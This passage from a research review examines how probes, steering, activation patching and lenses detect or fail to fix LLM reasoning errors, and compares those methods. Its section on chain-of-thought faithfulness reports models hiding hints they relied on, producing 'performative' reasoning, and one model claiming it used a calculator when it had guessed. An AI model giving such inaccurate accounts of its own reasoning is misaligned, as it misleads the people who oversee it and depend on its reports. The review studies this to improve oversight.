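The gap between what Qwen represents and what it reports is also smaller than the 53 points given by Basu and colleagues. They subtracted the share of hazards caught (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98%), which are different kinds of measure. A program counted a hazard as caught only if the response contained phrases such as "call your doctor", and a better version of the program raised Qwen's share to 73%. The probe's AUROC was already 96% at layer 0, so it may have relied largely on vocabulary and style. Doctors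 wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Classifying cases only by whether doctors wrote them would give an AUROC of about 83%.

### Mistakes on questions a model usually gets right

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studies errors that a model should be able to fix. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to that question were right. More than 99% of the wrong answers were that long, so the label mostly means an occasional mistake on a question the model usually gets right.

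A linear probe was trained to separate overthinking errors from other errors. The paper's abstract gives its balanced accuracy as 71.6%, but according to the main text that figure is its ordinary accuracy. Labelling every error "not overthinking" would score 66.7% on the same measure. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, was 62.3%, and it recognised only 34% of the overthinking errors. Another probe, which separated overthinking errors from right answers, reached 81.5%.

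Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, the layers and the strength. None significantly raised accuracy. Steering still changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail. In a typical configuration, it corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers but made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. Because about 65% of the answers were right before steering, the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because Liu sampled at a low but non-zero temperature and unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

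Steering every question along a direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The overthinking direction therefore seems to overlap with something the model needs to answer correctly. To check the code, Liu used it to steer Llama towards refusing borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 at the best setting.

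### Why reading a signal is easier than using it

The direction that best detects a property may differ from the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions given by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups, such as true and false answers, $\Sigma$ describes how much the hidden states vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points along $\Delta\mu$, the usual steering direction. When $\lambda$ is small, $w_\lambda$ gives more weight to hidden-state entries that vary little within each group.

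Suppose each hidden state consists of two independent numbers. The groups' means differ by 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, and the variance within each group is 10 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With $\lambda$ = 0, the probe's weights are 2/10 = 0.2 and 0.5/0.05 = 10. The probe therefore relies almost entirely on the second number, although most of the difference between the groups is in the first. The probe's direction is about 75 degrees away from the direction between the group means.

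In three models, the best direction for detecting truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$ when both were applied at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$. The mismatch between detecting and steering can't fully explain the medical failures, because both studies also steered with differences between averages.

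The choice of groups to compare also matters. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but adding the average difference between them made Gemma fabricate more answers. Gemma often made up answers to the invented questions, so the difference between those and the real ones may contain little about refusing. When Galeone and colleagues rotated another detection direction by 15 degrees towards one that produces refusals, Gemma refused 73% and 60% of the questions in two new sets of invented facts, but only 1.8% of the questions about real facts.

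A more basic problem is that a fixed vector can't contain a different answer for every question. On a multiple-choice test, it can make the model favour a particular letter. This happened when Liu's steering did harm, with one option receiving 33% to 52% of all answers. To get around this, Liu trained a small network that changes the hidden state by an amount that depends on that state. It repaired 140 answers and overturned 104 correct ones, raising accuracy by a statistically significant but modest 2.8 points.

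The signal may also come too late. Liu's main probe read the last token of the finished response. A probe for overthinking that read the end of the question, before the model had written anything, had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%. Even an early signal may not help much. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 3B predicted after the first step whether a maths solution would fail, with an AUROC of 0.79. Yet steering against the error direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 3 points. Replacing hidden states with those from a correct solution lowered accuracy from 65% to 35%, perhaps because the replacements didn't fit the surrounding text.

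Finally, an error that a probe detects may not be the one that makes the final answer wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected it with an AUROC above 0.98, but they were no better than chance at predicting which inserted errors would make the final answer wrong. When the model redid the faulty step, the probe flagged an error much less often, but accuracy did not improve. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without an inserted error, and inserting one lowered accuracy by another 4 to 8 points. Most failures therefore had other causes, which removing the inserted error could not fix.

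### What the successful interventions did differently

Steering works better when the desired change is the same every time, as with toxic text and declining to answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and compared errors that varied across samples with errors that the model kept repeating. Abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 points on the varying errors, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points on the repeated ones. The models also withheld 7, 3 and 1 points of right answers.

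The same steering rarely produced right answers. Among errors where at least one of five further samples had been right, it corrected 11%, 3% and 3% across the three models, while steering in a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such errors, too few for the differences to mean much.

The successes with retraction and conversational-role steering fit this pattern, since both only prompted a model to reconsider what it had written. A model can easily redo school arithmetic but can't check its answer to a medical question as easily. Copying a layer 22 hidden state into layer 1 worked differently, because it supplied the right sum for that problem early enough for the model to use it.

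In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied models that count objects in images. For each image, they steered from the probe's direction for the model's count towards the probe's direction for the true count. Accuracy rose on all four of their artificial datasets, while steering in random directions lowered it. This is good evidence that the probe's directions influence the count, but the repair requires knowing the true count. A practical version would steer towards the count that the probe predicts from the hidden state.

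### Using the signal only to decide what to do next

A probe can also choose among several sampled answers, trigger another attempt or make the model abstain, all without changing the hidden states. The obvious alternative to choosing with a probe is to take the most common answer. The last column below shows how often at least one of the sampled answers was right.

| Model and test | Samples | One answer | Most common answer | Probe's choice | Any sample right |
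|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions (Liu) | 10 | about 65% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, mathematics (Yuan and colleagues) | 12 | 60% | 75% | 62% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics (Yuan and colleagues) | 12 | 70% | 75% | 70% | 91% |

Probes add little when choosing among several answers to the same question, because recognising hard *questions* doesn't help to tell those answers apart. On factual questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that the probes' AUROC fell to about 0.65 among answers to the same question, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. The large gains from probe selection in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* came mainly on questions where the model didn't give the right answer more often than others, so a majority vote can't be expected to work.

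Triggering a retry helps only if the second attempt is better. When Yuan and colleagues used the answer key to find the wrong solutions and requested revisions of only those, about 3% were repaired and accuracy rose by 1 point. No detector could have done better with that revision prompt. Yet for around 90% of the problems, at least one of their 12 independent samples was right, which suggests that starting afresh works better than revising.

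*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) supports this, using a verifier instead of a probe. On hard arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 wrote a new solution whenever the verifier rejected the old one. This repaired 38.6% of its wrong answers and overturned 4.5% of its right ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 90%. Repeated self-correction repaired 8.8% and overturned 14.0%, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 39%. The new attempts also had extra guidance in the prompt, so starting fresh may not explain all of the improvement.

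Combining attempts can introduce new mistakes too. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a retry system whose final model must select an existing attempt, because when a model could write its own answer, it often solved the problem again and got it wrong. Goel and colleagues' best method likewise sampled several versions of the next step and used the probe to choose one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong, which is promising but a very small result.

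El-Shangiti and colleagues achieved the largest reported gain from a probe-triggered recheck. They asked the model again only when a detector flagged its count, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. The task was favourable, with only nine possible counts, and for some models the detector was almost perfect on the artificial images.

Retrying selectively can save a lot of computation even where it doesn't raise accuracy. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained to respond "I don't know" when unsure got up to 16 attempts at each maths problem and stopped at its first real answer. It scored 90.3% with an average of 1.43 attempts. A related model scored 91.05% when the most common of its 16 answers was used. The model's written response triggered each retry, so this method needs no access to hidden states.

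A model that lacks the knowledge to correct its answer can request help instead. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe to decide when a "student" model should send a question to a "teacher" model. The teacher's reply is external feedback, so a fair baseline would send the same number of questions at random times.

Probes are best suited to deciding when to abstain, because that requires recognising hard questions. When Liu's model answered only the 60% of medical questions with the highest probe scores, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Choosing the most common of ten answers was about as accurate on all the questions, but took ten times as much computation. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on token probabilities.

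*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model that runs its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. When 30% of answers were withheld, accuracy was 92.6% with a probe and surface features, and 88.4% with surface features alone. A second probe, which read only the text before the answer, did not measurably improve on a baseline that included how many other samples agreed.

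Sadeghi and Becker combined the two uses by steering towards "unknown" only on questions a probe had flagged. For the same loss of correct answers, this produced more abstentions on varying errors than steering every question: 29 points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma. A simpler trigger, the model's uncertainty about its first token, worked better than the probe in Llama and worse in Qwen.

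## What these methods can and cannot show about reasoning

A probe that predicts errors can help a model decide when to abstain, whatever signal the probe relies on. To explain why the model made an error, researchers also have to rule out that the probe detects something that merely correlates with wrong answers, such as the question's length or difficulty.

### What a probe is reading

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested one such confound, prompt length. Qwen3-4B solved 40.1% of 444 programming tasks on its first try. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, predicted which programs would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt scored 0.657, well above chance.

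To find out how much of the probe's success came from prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from length, then subtracted the prediction. Suppose one number usually rises by 0.01 with each extra token. For a prompt 200 tokens longer than average, the line predicts a value 2 above average, so if the actual value is 2.3 above average, 0.3 remains. A new probe trained on these remainders scored 0.842, so length accounts for little of the original result.

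Other confounds are still possible. For example, the tasks came in three difficulty levels, so the probe could be detecting difficulty. Testing it within each level would help check this. A stricter baseline is a probe on a different model's hidden states. In the earlier experiments on facts and mathematics, such probes generally did about as well as probes on the model's own hidden states.

Control tasks deal with another problem, which is that a flexible probe can memorise its training data. In a control task, researchers replace the real labels with random ones. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the difference, called selectivity:

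$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}$$

A probe that scores 85% on the real labels and 80% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation may account for most of its accuracy. The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs in the test data, such as particular words, or no probe could beat chance on them. But random labels are unrelated to prompt length, so a probe that used only length could still have high selectivity, which is why a control task can't replace a baseline for each likely confound.

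Neither check shows that the model uses the information. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the probe's direction $w$ from the hidden state $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Removing the probe's direction $w$ = (0, 2) from $h$ = (3, 1) leaves (3, 0), which contains nothing the probe can detect. If the model then performs much worse than it does with a random direction removed, it probably relied on the information. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have a second copy elsewhere, as Gemma did when researchers erased the newline after its answer. Removing a direction can also damage unrelated information that overlaps with it.

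Di Cicco also wanted to test whether successful self-repairs move the hidden state in a consistent direction. After each failure, the model received its previous program and the error message and tried again, up to four times. Only 20 of the 266 failed programs were repaired, 14 of them on the first repair attempt. Twenty repairs are far too few to estimate a direction in a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, so whether such a direction exists remains unknown.

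### Knowing that an answer is wrong, and knowing where it went wrong

To repair a long solution, a model needs to know where to go back to. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can find that point. They collected 144,000 chains of thought on hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For every wrong chain, they had the model continue from various points, usually 8 or 16 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

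They sorted the failures by whether the model could still have recovered, counting a success rate of 10% or less as no real chance:

- In a capability gap, the model had no real chance from the start. These made up 53% of the larger model's failures.
- In about 38%, the model had a chance until some fatal step, after which it had none.
- In a near miss (about 9%), it still had a chance at every point tested but finished with a wrong answer.

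The definition of a fatal step allows for self-correction. Suppose the success rates from the start and after each of five steps are 75%, 50%, 0%, 50%, 0% and 0%. The fatal step is step 4 rather than step 2, because the model recovers at step 3.

A probe trained on hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model wrote about checking or backtracking, scored 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require before crediting the hidden states.

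The probe was also least accurate on solutions with a fatal step, where accuracy would matter most. For the larger model, it rated 81.5% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong, compared with 46.6% of the near misses. But when the researchers trained a second probe differently on the same hidden states, it tended to rate near misses higher than solutions with a fatal step. The first probe's result therefore doesn't show that fatal errors leave little trace in the hidden states. Because the ranking depends on how the researchers trained the probe, a single probe can't show how the model itself distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

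Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could locate the fatal step better than a rule that always picks the same fraction of the way through the reasoning, since fatal steps usually come about 70% to 75% of the way through. On 2,289 new failures by the smaller model, a probe trained to find the fatal step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule. The probe did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. For the larger model, they tested only a less direct kind of probe, which scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

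The hidden states may still contain the location of the error. Averaging five of the probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two set-ups. The labels were noisy, because they came from at most 16 continuations and the researchers tested only about 60% of the steps. The researchers also read many hidden states slightly too early in the text. Repeating the test with correct positions and more continuations would show whether the hidden states lack the location or the probes failed to find it. For now, the test shows that these probes could often detect that a solution had failed but could not locate the error, which may be one reason it has been so hard to turn error signals into repairs.

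### What patching leaves out

Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe that the model uses something, but the component it identifies may be only part of the mechanism.

Removing a component can understate its importance because backup components may take over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 small had to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Removing all three changed the difference between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

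Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring the effect of removing each head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. A backup's effect is much larger when the main heads are missing. Ranking heads by this increase identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads found this way to a version of the circuit without its backups cut a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Circuits in general are seldom complete, and Barez and colleagues estimate that they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

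Components can also interact. If patching head B changes a logit difference by 0.5, that figure might not hold once an earlier head, A, has changed too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't test this, and propose a comparison of four runs:

$$\text{interaction} = (y_{A'B'} - y_{A'B}) - (y_{AB'} - y_{AB})$$

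Here $y$ is the logit difference, and a prime marks a head whose output the researcher has replaced. Suppose replacing B lowers $y$ from 3.0 to 2.5 when A is normal, but only from 2.0 to 1.9 when A has also been replaced. The interaction is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so most of B's effect depended on A. Ordinary patching omits both runs in the first bracket, because B recomputes its output whenever A changes.

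For one pair of heads in the GPT-2 circuit, B's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so single patches were reliable there. A repeat on 24 new prompts gave a similar result. Kadu and colleagues call this result exploratory. Only the extra tests can show whether single patches are also reliable in other circuits, including the arithmetic ones.

A third difficulty is that an intervention may put the model into a state it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common methods, including patching with average differences, and found that all three produced hidden states measurably different from natural ones. The model's response may then come from computations it doesn't normally perform. This is a particular worry for the consistency heads, since the researchers amplified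 the copied attention patterns about threefold.

Researchers can check for unnatural activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the natural ones, whose mean is $\mu$ and whose covariance is $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

It flags activations with $D$ above 2 and treats them as suspect if the patch has at least 10% of the effect under study. A fixed threshold of 2 seems too low for activations with many dimensions. If a natural activation consists of 1,000 independent, normally distributed numbers, its $D$ is typically about 32. It would be better to set the threshold using natural activations that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

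No single test solves all these problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, recommends combining tests of whether patching restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The explanation for missed arithmetic errors has some of this support, since supplying the sum earlier helped in all four models.

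### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought, which seems to avoid these technical problems. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three properties. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. If a model writes a wrong sum in its reasoning and then gives the right answer, the reasoning is not sufficient.

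Chains of thought are often incomplete as well. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that reasoning models often did so less than 20% of the time (cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026). *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a more blatant case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator on a problem, but a graph of its internal computation showed that it had guessed.

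A model can also keep writing out its reasoning after that reasoning has stopped affecting the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) calls such text "performative" because, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) explains, the model has already settled on its answer. This fits the finding that most reflections only confirm an earlier answer.

Chua and Evans, however, found reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable ordinary models, although *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that they used only one kind of hint and one dataset. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the task. This makes sense because a model can follow a hint without writing anything, but it may need to write down intermediate results to do a long calculation.

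For self-correction, a recalculation is better evidence than a statement such as "I have checked this". A researcher can change one number in the recalculation, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer changes accordingly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes this kind of test, in which researchers insert errors and measure their effect.

### How models explain their own mistakes

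A model's explanation of its own mistake is even weaker evidence. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain its choices.

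DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of 114 cases, and in the passages Lee read, the word usually referred to the model's own reasoning. Yet when the models saw only the answers, DeepSeek V4 was the most confident, at 88%, and the least accurate, at 23%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate at 94%, used such words in only 18 of 96 explanations.

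Lee's results show that a model can describe a bias fluently and still have it. The description may be correct, since DeepSeek's errors do look like stereotyping. The study can't show whether explaining a mistake prevents the next one, because each session started afresh. Lee also used only three texts, and counted words instead of having people judge the explanations.

The larger problem is that the model already has the right answer when it explains its choice, so it can produce a plausible reason without access to what caused that choice. Researchers could test for such access by giving a second model the same texts, the first model's choices and the right answers. If the second model's explanations were just as good, the first model's explanations would give no evidence of such access.

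Lee's data also allow a more direct test. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from "a community-college biology final" lowered its accuracy from 94% to 69%. If its explanations in those sessions rarely mention the exam, they leave out something that affected its choices, as explanations did in the experiments with hints.

### From small models to current ones

Most of the internal experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and short answers. Researchers need access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give for their best models, and the methods need more computing power as models grow.

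In Llama 3.3 70B, the tuned lens needs a translation matrix of about 67 million numbers for each layer. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, report that earlier work had trained lenses only for models with up to 20 billion parameters. They replaced each matrix with a simpler one that has about a million trained numbers, and trained 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model. They also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, which shows that training is possible at that size but gives little evidence about how the model works.

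The lenses covered several kinds of component, and the places where a behaviour was easiest to see were not always the best places to change it. Barez and colleagues also warn that a tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction, so it may not show the steps that led to it. If an answer wavers between layers under one lens, the pattern might look different under another.

One alternative is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic applied to its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates which words a hidden state tends to make the model write, either next or later on:

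$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. The other steps are the ones the model normally uses to convert a hidden state into word probabilities.

The lens revealed concepts missing from Claude's output. When Claude read faulty code, the lens showed that it had registered the bug. When researchers began Claude's turn with text that went against its preferences, the lens showed the word "BUT". This setup resembles the experiments that planted errors in a model's own turn, so researchers could use the lens to test whether a large model registers such an error even when it doesn't correct it. Suppressing the representations that the lens detects left Claude's writing fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning, which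 suggests that this reasoning depends on them. However, the lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Behavioural tests have covered stronger models than internal tests have. In these tests, the strongest reasoning models almost always reject a solution whose working and answer are both wrong, so an explanation of why small models accept a repeated arithmetic error may not apply to them.

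A finding is more credible when it replicates across models, as the signal at the newline did in Gemma and Qwen, or when methods that could fail for different reasons agree on it. Two probes trained on the same labels can share a confound, but a confound is less likely to explain why a probe and an intervention both point to the same layers. The table lists what each method can establish by itself and a test that would strengthen the result.

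| Method | Access needed | Claim it can support | Test that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting overturned and repaired answers | Answers and correct labels | Revision helps or harms under this prompt | Have the model answer again without a review |
| Removing parts of the prompt | Token probabilities | The new answer depends on that text | Substitute neutral text, and remove several parts together |
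| Linear probe | Hidden states | The hidden states contain information that predicts correctness | Compare with length, difficulty and another model, then remove the probe's direction |
| Tuned lens | Hidden states and output matrix | A layer's hidden state predicts a particular answer | Patch that layer and see whether the answer changes |
| Activation patching | Ability to replace activations | A component affects the difference between two runs | Patch components jointly, look for backups and check for unnatural activations |
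| Circuit tracing | All activations and gradients | A small set of connections reproduces the behaviour | Test it on the model's errors and on new kinds of prompt |
| Steering | Ability to change hidden states | A direction influences how often a behaviour occurs | Compare with random directions, and report overturn and repair rates separately |
| Reading the written reasoning | Full text of the reasoning | The model wrote out a doubt or a check | Change a step and see whether the answer follows |
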